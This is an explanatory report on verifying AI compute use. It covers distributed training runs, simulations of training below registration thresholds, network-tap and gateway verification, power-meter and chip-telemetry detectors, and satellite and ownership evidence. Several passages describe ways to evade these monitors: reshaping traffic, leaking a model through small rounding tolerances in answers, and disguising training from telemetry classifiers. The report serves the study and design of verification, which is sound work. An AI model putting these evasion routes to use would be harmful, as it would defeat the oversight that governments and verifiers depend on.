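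Up to 20 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication. Seventy seconds is too short for the link speeds they assume, which are at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With the compression they describe, one update is about 2 gigabytes and would take 145 seconds to upload. Downloading the other 19 updates, or 38 gigabytes, would take about ten minutes. The real connections were probably faster. Someone watching a participant's connection would see an upload of about 2 gigabytes and a download 19 times as large roughly every 21 minutes.

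*Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days while joining and leaving freely. The run used pipeline parallelism, so no participant had the whole model. Traffic should therefore have flowed steadily between neighbouring stages instead of in one large exchange per round.

### Private fibre and rented capacity

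An operator that owns the fibre between its sites controls nearly everything an outsider could measure. The traffic doesn't cross any other company's network, so it doesn't appear in any carrier's flow records. An outsider would need the operator's own records or a physical tap on the cable, which in practice only a state could install.

What a tap reveals depends on how the operator encrypts the traffic. If the operator encrypts each packet separately, an observer could still see a burst every 11.9 seconds. But much long-distance optical equipment transmits a constant signal whether or not it has data to send. If the operator encrypts that whole signal, the observer can't tell a busy link from an idle one.

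Laying fibre requires permits and contractors, and renting it requires a lease, so paper records may be more informative than the light in the cable. A new high-capacity route between two sites with very large power supplies suggests that the owner wants them to work together. However, these records show a link's capacity but not how it is used. They can also miss a link, because operators reuse old cables. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* reports that part of Microsoft's network is fibre from earlier acquisitions. The absence of new cable is weak evidence against a distributed run, because even a full gradient exchange for the example run would fit into the spare capacity of one existing fibre pair.

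When an operator rents capacity, the carrier knows at least which two buildings it connects and how fast the link is. The carrier may see nothing else if the operator rents a whole optical channel, but it can keep flow records if the operator buys ordinary Internet service. In those records, plain DiLoCo on the two-site example would appear as 800 gigabytes in each direction every 99 minutes for 30 days, with each exchange taking about a minute on a 100-gigabit link. The symmetry suggests training rather than backups, which mostly go one way, but it isn't proof, because two databases that copy each other's changes also send data both ways.

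*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests asking Internet providers to look for suspicious transfers of this kind, but says competent adversaries might evade detection. Rahman is more pessimistic, because the operator can change the volume and route of its traffic without slowing the training. In his simulations, a site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is within the capacity of the average American connection (310 for downloads and 57 for uploads). He says more research is needed to establish whether such detection is feasible.

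### Measuring open swarms

A swarm is a group of machines with different owners that train one model together. If a swarm is open to anyone, an observer can join it and watch from inside. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues used to count them. An average of 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the system accepted an average of 16.9 updates. At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. The true number of participants may be higher, because identities can change hands.

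Counting the identities in a run is easier than locating the machines. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare instead of connecting to each other, and every participant could see the storage locations. Someone who joined could therefore record each update's size and arrival time, but only Cloudflare would have seen the IP addresses the updates came from. Like the mining pools that helped to map Bitcoin, Cloudflare could in principle use those addresses to produce a similar map. In a swarm whose members connect directly, a machine that joined could list its partners' IP addresses, and delay measurements could then narrow down their locations. Even then, one identity may represent a whole room of accelerators, and one owner may hold several identities.

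Open swarms are the easiest multi-site runs to study and probably the least worrying, since their organisers advertise for participants and publish the results. A closed group could use similar methods without a public ledger, and an uninvited observer would then have to look for unusual traffic. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience already restricted who could take part.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how large a model a determined developer could train without any site big enough to attract attention. He used the strictest rule he could find, a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. He assumed the developer had two years and home-quality Internet connections, with speeds of 100 megabits a second and a delay of 100 milliseconds.

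The simulator starts with the operations the hardware performs and subtracts two kinds of loss. The first comes from splitting the run, because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and compression distorts their updates. Subtracting this loss gives the effective computation. The second loss comes from limited memory, because each site can hold only a fairly small model. The developer therefore trains a small model for far too long, and a single cluster could reach the same quality with less computation.

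| Effective operations | Hardware | Cost | Operations one cluster would need for equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 sites with 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 sites with 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 sites with 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 sites with 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could use unregistered hardware to exceed every existing or proposed limit on training computation. He considers the limits of 10^24 operations in the proposed agreement, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.

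The last column shows why the result is less alarming at the top of the range. To reach 10^26 effective operations, the hardware must perform about 2.5 × 10^26, and the developer gets a model that one cluster could have trained with a twelfth of that. At 10^24 the penalty almost disappears, and two rooms of equipment are enough. Splitting a run is therefore a much bigger problem for strict rules than for lenient ones.

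The larger figures are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which came out after he had built the simulator, did better than he had assumed, and he raised the default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. But he also assumes, in the developer's favor, that the developer never runs out of fresh training text and can keep the operation secret for up to two years, though he says six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds.

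### How far this weakens verification

Sarbakysh and Moskvin are more hopeful than Rahman about network limits, though they accept that better methods may work within them. Rahman considers unmonitored accelerators on connections that anyone can buy, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider known accelerators whose links a verifier can restrict. Rahman's figures support such restrictions. Cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the cost of reaching 10^25 effective operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second is slightly stricter. Rahman rejects bandwidth caps because a regulator would have to impose them on ordinary broadband customers, but that objection doesn't apply inside a declared data centre.

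Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the sites get smaller, but that controlling known sites and tracking new chips remain possible because both work chip by chip. Baker and colleagues also want states to be able to rule out large, scattered collections of chips, but they limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while Rahman's run at 10^25 operations needs only 544 chips.

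The harshest sceptics think the whole approach will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would take total control of the world's computers. The paper warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling, but says it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the most advanced models. The size of Covenant-72B suggests that distributed training was still far behind in mid-2026.

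Rahman's preferred remedies mostly don't depend on network evidence. Splitting a run wastes computation, so the developer has to buy more chips, and those purchases are more likely to show up in a registry. The run at 10^26 operations needs about 75,000 H100s, over half the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024. He would also make owners register clusters with a lot of accelerator memory, even if the clusters have little computing power. Training the example model takes about 6.4 terabytes of memory, so it wouldn't fit on a site with sixteen GH200s, which have 2.3 terabytes in total. *The Closing Window* also suggests a memory limit as a first response. If that failed, regulators could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to track far more owners and intrude on them more.

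## Checking an operator's declaration with network taps

If an operator agrees to inspection, the verifier no longer has to infer everything from traffic patterns. The operator can declare what its cluster is doing, and the verifier can check the declaration against records the operator couldn't alter. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link, provide these records. Someone has to install them on site, so they work only at sites the verifier already knows about.

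The most detailed plans come from Naci Cankaya and several collaborators. The plans are meant for an agreement between rival states, so the system has to protect the operator's secrets from the verifier as well as catch an operator that cheats.

### The procedure

1. The operator declares the code, data and models its accelerators are using.
2. Taps copy the traffic on the cluster's links. A processor behind each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and sends it to the verifier with the time.
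3. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what each hash covers.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
5. The operator enters this data into a protected cluster with no other outside connections. The cluster hashes the data again to confirm that it matches what the tap recorded, then repeats the declared computation and compares the results.
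6. The verifier learns whether everything matched, and nothing else about the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The first prompt produces a 120-token answer, and the second produces a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to submit both prompts and both answers, and the protected cluster has to reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

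A successful check confirms only that one piece of declared work took place. To rule out hidden work, the verifier has to add up the declared work and compare it with what the hardware could have done. If random checks keep succeeding and the declared work would have kept the accelerators busy, there was no time for other significant work. An operator could still hide work by understating the speed of its machines, so the verifier needs its own estimate of their capacity.

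### Why a hash commits the operator

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, so the protected cluster can check what the operator submits. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, so the verifier can hold the hash without learning the content. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is practically impossible, so the operator can't later substitute records that look more innocent.

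Ordinary checksums don't prevent substitution. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a test report by the British engineering company Amodo, shows that the amount in a payment message can be changed from 1,000 to 9,000 without changing the checksum, by also changing six characters of padding.

The hash also has to be long enough to avoid accidental matches. With N possible hashes, the first match should appear after about √(πN/2) packets have been hashed. A 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million packets a second. At that rate, the first accidental match should come after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

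Hashing doesn't protect data that the verifier can guess. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month, one chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could reveal most sequences of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering 100 packets with each hash.

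### How many checks are enough

If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. If the operator falsifies only 0.1%, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of the complete system, points out that the required number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. It estimates that a service with 200,000 accelerators handles 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover about one in 5.7 million of them.

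Checking a training run takes much more computing, because each step depends on all the steps before it. Suppose the operator of the example run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. That makes almost 2,200 checkpoints of 5.6 terabytes each, or 12 petabytes in total. A protected cluster of 128 accelerators would need 21 hours to repeat the 100 steps between two checkpoints. Checking 300 of these intervals would take almost nine months and cover about 14% of the run.

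nacicankaya suggests a cheaper method for training, in which the tap captures a sample of the gradient traffic and the protected cluster repeats only the part of the computation that produced it. In the example run, one copy's share of a step would take 128 accelerators about 12 seconds. That is practical only if the operator has saved the state of the model shortly before the sampled step.

### Tap positions and their cost

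The table gives nacicankaya's estimates as a share of the cost of the whole data centre.

| Position | What the taps record | Cost | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boundary | Prompts, answers, commands and downloads | Under 0.01% | Work whose results stay inside |
| Storage links | Datasets read, models loaded, checkpoints saved | 0.3–0.5% | Undeclared use of a model that is already loaded |
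| Optical compute links | Samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Exchanges inside a rack or below the tapped level |

Tapping the boundary is cheap because little traffic crosses it. nacicankaya takes the earlier estimate of 600 gigabits a second for a site with 200,000 accelerators serving users, and multiplies it by 100 to be safe. Handling that much traffic would take about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each, or $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion. The $885,000 covers only parts, and leaves out the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop the operator from routing traffic around the taps.

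The storage estimate is less consistent. The parts listed for a unit of 256 accelerators, worth about $12 million, cost $35,000–60,000 in total, which matches the 0.3–0.5% in the table. An appendix to the same research note gives 0.6–0.75%. This higher figure would fit better if the operator also had to spend about $40,000 replacing transceivers that don't work with taps.

The compute links carry far too much traffic to keep. The same unit has 256 optical fibres to other units, which together can carry about 200 terabits a second. nacicankaya proposes tapping every fibre and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the hashing equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2%. The operator wouldn't know which fibre the verifier was recording, and a single block of gradients is distinctive enough to identify the computation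 that produced it. Each transfer would need a label giving the job, layer and training step so that the verifier wouldn't have to search the whole recomputation for a match.

Tapping individual chips would reveal even more. Baker and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, because a chip exchanges terabytes of data per second with its memory and neighbouring chips, compared with around 100 gigabytes per second on a server's network links.

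The supply of optical switches could delay a worldwide system more than cost could. Compute taps for the world's stock of accelerators, about 15 million H100-equivalents by the note's estimate, would need some 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. nacicankaya would therefore start with boundary taps, add storage taps within about a year, and build up the compute taps over several years.

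### Optical power, copper links and large pods

The simplest tap is a glass splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fibre to the verifier's equipment. It needs no power supply and doesn't slow the traffic, but the normal receiver gets less light.

Engineers measure the loss of light in decibels, and a loss of 3 decibels halves the light. Under one common standard for 400-gigabit links, the loss a link can tolerate between transmitter and receiver may be as low as 2.7 decibels. Four connectors account for 1.4 decibels of that. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light adds up to 0.8 more, which can leave only about half a decibel for everything else.

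nacicankaya considers this workable on single-mode fibre, the type that usually connects pods. But the note also cites measurements from Meta in which the received power varied widely between links, and it expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause more failures. Even a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job.

In a more encouraging test by Corning, which makes optical taps, one tapped 400-gigabit link worked without errors on less than a third of the power its standard specifies. This suggests the standard leaves a generous margin, but a test of one link can't show how thousands would behave after years of use.

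The verifier's equipment has to work with the small share of light it receives, and this gets harder as links get faster. When the signalling rate doubles, the best published receivers of the simplest type need about three times as much light, so the next generation of links will probably need amplifiers. Multimode fibre, a cheaper type used inside many pods, has no suitable amplifier. Replacing it would add about 0.1% to the cost of the data centre if the operator planned for it from the start, and about 1% if the operator did it later.

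Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect accelerators within many racks. A tap on a copper cable would have to read the electrical signal and resend it, which adds about 60 nanoseconds per tap with current equipment. Switch chips could instead copy the traffic without slowing it, but only the chips' maker could add this feature. nacicankaya expects that either approach would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

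This blind spot is growing because manufacturers are connecting more accelerators by copper. Nvidia connects 72 in its current racks and plans a rack with 576. nacicankaya thinks one rack of that size could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026.

Google's TPU pods have a similar blind spot for a different reason. They use optical fibre, but each fibre carries light in both directions at the same wavelength. The parts that separate the two directions use up much of the spare optical power, and Google's optical switches use up more, leaving less for a tap. The example run fits inside one pod of over 9,000 chips, so taps on the pod's outer links would miss it entirely, and the verifier would have to rely on taps at the boundary and on the storage links.

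### A gateway with no jointly trusted processor

Each side has reason to distrust a tap's processor if the other supplied it, because the verifier's could leak secrets and the operator's could report false hashes. Inspecting the chip may not reveal tampering. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes a fault that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers created it by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

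Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. They build on an idea in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a "digital perimeter" that records all traffic into and out of a cluster. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every connection between the cluster and the outside world, and traffic leaving the cluster would pass through these stages:

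1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, since the operator could hide messages there. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of the packets.
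4. The operator's equipment forwards the hashes to the verifier, also on a fixed schedule, so that the verifier's processor can't leak secrets through timing.

Glass splitters between the stages let both the operator and the verifier check the hashes. The operator receives a copy of every hash and recalculates the hash from its own data. The verifier receives a copy of what the operator's equipment forwards and confirms that no hash has changed. A splitter has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it much more easily than they could inspect a processor.

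The overwritten headers need random values, but if one side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them. The gateway therefore uses a digital coin flip, in which each side picks a binary number and commits to it, for instance by publishing a hash, before both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. Both sides can prepare their numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets.

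The operator would need a lot of storage, but it is cheap. For 100,000 accelerators that serve users around the clock, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes of original data a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. The example cluster's share would be about 100 petabytes and €1.8 million. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own wrapper and that the operator compresses nothing.

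### Prototypes and tests

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handles about 39 megabits a second, while the example cluster would send about 25 gigabits a second when serving users. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months. It could consist of one server that runs a model, a gateway, and a second server that checks the results.

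Many of the parts needed for this check already exist. Stock exchanges use taps with programmable chips to record and timestamp trading traffic, and Deutsche Börse has disclosed using dozens. Researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

Amodo tested whether ordinary hardware could hash the traffic on a full 400-gigabit link. It sent artificial traffic from one server to another, which had a 32-core processor, and tried several hash functions. The two fastest, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but not with packets of 512 bytes or less.

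Despite their good throughput, these two functions don't suit the gateway design because both need a secret key. The operator would need the key to check the verifier's hashes, and could then use it to look for different data that gives the same hash. Neither function is designed to prevent this. Of the functions Amodo reports testing, only BLAKE3 works without a key, and it kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

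Amodo also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Its hardware acceleration levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second because every packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo concludes that a server on every link would probably be unacceptable at a site with more than 10,000 links, and that some systems will need purpose-built or programmable chips. nacicankaya calculates from published designs that a mid-range programmable chip could hash 400 gigabits a second using less than a quarter of its capacity, but Amodo has not yet tested this.

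The number of hashes is also a problem. A full link carries about 32 million 1,500-byte packets a second. If each packet gets a 16-byte hash, the verifier receives 44 terabytes of hashes a day from one link. Using one hash for every 1,000 packets reduces that to 44 gigabytes.

Progress on other parts of the system is uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo, which finds significant progress on the algorithms. The report rates four other areas as not on track, including the security of recomputation servers and ways to ensure taps are properly installed. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not begun.

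### Encrypted links

A tap can hash encrypted data as easily as plain text, but the hash is useful later only if the operator keeps the encryption keys along with the data. Cankaya and colleagues assume that traffic reaches the site encrypted, and they place the gateway behind the point where the operator decrypts it. According to nacicankaya's note, boundary traffic is often already unencrypted, so practice probably varies between companies.

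Trusted execution environments make this check difficult because these protected areas of a chip hide data and keys even from the machine's owner. If the keys never leave the chip, the operator can't supply them. Nvidia is extending this protection to the links between its accelerators, though nacicankaya expects that doing so without slowing training will require the Rubin generation or later. Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt the links between their own accelerators.

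An agreement could require operators to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that workshop participants found this might conflict with the encryption requirements of Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. Alternatively, a tap could decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but this would be more complicated and would probably slow the link.

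### Inexact recomputation and hidden channels

Accelerators round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the software and on how many requests the accelerator handles together. A tiny difference sometimes changes a token, and then the hash no longer matches.

The verifier could tolerate small differences, but an operator could use that tolerance to hide information in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token could still get past a good check. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators generating text at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The example cluster could leak about 1.6 megabits a second and would need about 45 days to copy out its own 800-gigabyte model. Both figures assume that the operator controls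 every answer the site sends.

Making the recomputation exact would be better. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. DeepSeek has also released code meant to give the same result however many requests run together, with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log these conditions for every computation. Training has more sources of variation, including the order in which results from many accelerators are added together, which the recomputation would have to match.

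The protected cluster can repeat the work on untrusted accelerators. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a simple computer that the verifier trusts gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so the accelerator can match that result only by doing the computation.

Other hidden channels are much slower. The operator could signal through faked hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about a kilobit a day. nacicankaya guesses that strict rules on what may leave a site could reduce the hidden capacity of its other traffic to around 100 bits a second, and calls measuring this the most important open question for boundary taps. Smuggling out 0.1% of the text generated by a 100,000-accelerator site would take at least 1.6 megabits a second.

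Even a very slow channel can carry a short answer, such as whether a secret experiment worked. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, because users' prompts can contain anything. An operator could therefore start secret work inside a monitored cluster more easily than it could get large results out.

Wiping the cluster's memory would limit what secret work could leave behind. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for samples to confirm that the data is still there and leaves no room for anything else. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours on a machine with Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly because of slow disks, or 43 minutes without the disks. This rules out daily wipes, but occasional ones might be acceptable.

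### Confidentiality and false alarms

Only the protected cluster holds both the operator's data and the verifier's software. In the working draft, each side runs its own computers there and checks the other's results, and the only output is a short message in an agreed format. Splitters let the operator see everything the verifier receives.

Lawfare describes a partial precedent, a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code before running it on private data. But such demonstrations depend on chips designed for secret computation, so the participants have to trust the chips' maker, and rival states may not trust it.

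Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the protected cluster unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. One existing system takes about 800 accelerator-seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. By the working draft's calculation, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Proofs for larger models would take more computation, and the draft's estimate for a model 100 times as large is an extrapolation.

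A software bug or a flipped bit can also change a hash, so a failed check doesn't prove cheating. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, the operator can pass off cheating as a malfunction. The draft calls for tests to establish how often mismatches occur without cheating, and for an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but leaves the procedure for later.

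### Undeclared links and sites

This assumes that the taps cover every way in and out. One untapped cable could carry more data than all the hidden channels in the monitored traffic. Inspectors have to trace the cables when the taps are installed, and guards or cameras have to watch for new ones afterwards. Inspectors also have to consider radio signals and signals sent through the power supply, which the working draft ranks as the fastest routes that bypass the network. The draft recommends radio jamming and filters on the power lines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a version of the same design, treats physical security as a prerequisite for the rest.

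Taps can't find a data centre that the operator hasn't declared. A state could pass every check at ten declared sites while training a model at an undeclared eleventh. A reader of the working draft raised this objection and said both sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. The author agreed that the problem was very important but treated it as outside the design's scope and more political than technical.

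## Weighing network evidence against other evidence

Satellite images, electricity use, chip readings and ownership records can fill some of the gaps in network evidence. But they are evidence of different things, and several can be misleading for the same reason, so an analyst can't simply count how many suggest training.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures the sites in its public database of AI data centres. Most leads come from company announcements, news reports and social media. The researchers then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area for freshly cleared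 land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site uses, because the chips turn their electricity into heat:

power of the computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / overhead.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches a permit document. The group expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Larger errors happen when the researchers misidentify equipment. They once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans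 outside.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. On 3 December the group estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten put the coverage at 15%, but they used an older version of the database and counted chips instead of capacity. The database favours large sites, so a cluster's absence from it means little.

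Small sites are harder to recognise because they need no unusual cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

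Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection limit of 10 megawatts from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that includes the 8-megawatt example cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't think anyone can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its operator actively hides it.

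The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that recognising a data centre's main features takes a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so they are a cheap way to check a suspected site but an expensive way to search a whole country. In the report's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images didn't always match what the companies had announced. The report cites two sceptics, Heim and Pilz, who argue that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. The report accepts that images can't show the chips, but defends them as an independent check on construction and rough capacity.

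### Electricity records and power meters

A utility can search its records for large loads that stay nearly constant day and night, since most commercial buildings use less power at night. The resulting list is short enough to check only if the search is limited to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines also have large, constant loads, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone. A site with its own power plant may barely appear in a utility's records.

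A fast meter on the site's electricity supply might also show what the site is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on power dropping whenever accelerators stop computing to exchange gradients. In its simulations, these drops happen about once a second, at a rate that drifts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham adapted a tracking method from sonar. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in every frame, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly.

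When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of the simulated training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The tracker still detected every run when training accounted for only a fifth of the AI workload's power.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only large variations in the amount of work per training step were effective. The strongest version hid the run in 73% of five-minute recordings without slowing the accelerators. But a small test model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, and this figure could be quite different for a large run. When the tracker combined its results over a day, it detected 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site.

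Batteries could also flatten the load, and a site may install them anyway to protect the grid. A second meter between the batteries and the accelerators would still record how the accelerators' power draw rises and falls.

The main weakness of these results is that all the power recordings were simulated. The model of training power follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. They also searched only for rhythms that repeat about every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The example run has 11.9-second steps, so its main rhythm would be outside that range. A 16-second frame covers 16 steps of a one-second rhythm, but 16 steps of the example run would take more than three minutes. The verifier could use longer frames and recordings, but nobody has reported how well that works.

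### Chip telemetry

Accelerators continuously measure their own power, temperature, memory use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine such readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and covered training, inference, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

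The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. Accuracy was almost as high with five seconds of data as with thirty. The classifier also worked well on a chip model absent from its training data, provided that the data covered the other eight.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then tried to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the disguises. They tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguises after training it on the other 19. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several accelerators. The hardest cases came from an evader who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. On unseen disguises of this kind, the classifier's accuracy was only 43% to 87%.

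These tests used at most eight accelerators, all in one machine. If the 3.06% rate applied to the example cluster while it was serving users, about 250 of its 8,192 accelerators would appear to be training at any moment. If the errors were independent, this would be easy to distinguish from real training, when nearly all the accelerators should appear to be training. But accelerators running the same software could all produce the same error at once.

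Rahman and Tajdari also assume that hardware protects the sensors, the classifier and the connection to the verifier from tampering by the operator. A power meter outside the operator's control doesn't need that protection, but it can't show which chips are training.

### Ownership records

Sales records and company accounts can reveal who has enough chips for a large run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder can also be traced, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The same million chips would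 be enough for more than 120 clusters the size of the example.

A list of owners doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them. Permits may give the address, and a location check can confirm roughly where chips are if they respond to it. Cloud companies rent accelerators to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes can't identify the user even when it has detailed information about the building.

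### Comparing the sources

The cluster sizes in the table assume that the operator isn't hiding.

| Evidence | Question it answers best | Access needed | Smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| External traffic | Does the site serve users? | A carrier's links, or a state's interception | No clear limit; training may be invisible at any size |
| Internal flow records | Is it training, and how large is the run? | The operator's or cloud provider's network | Two machines |
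| Satellite images | Where is a large site, and how much power can it use? | None | About 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Utility records | Where are the large, constant loads? | The utility's cooperation | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, with many similar loads |
| Fast power meter | Does the load have a rhythm like training? | A meter on the site's supply | Not yet established |
| Chip telemetry | Is this chip training? | Protected readings from every machine | One accelerator |
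| Ownership records | Who has how many chips? | Public documents, or chip makers' sales records | One chip, if the records are complete |

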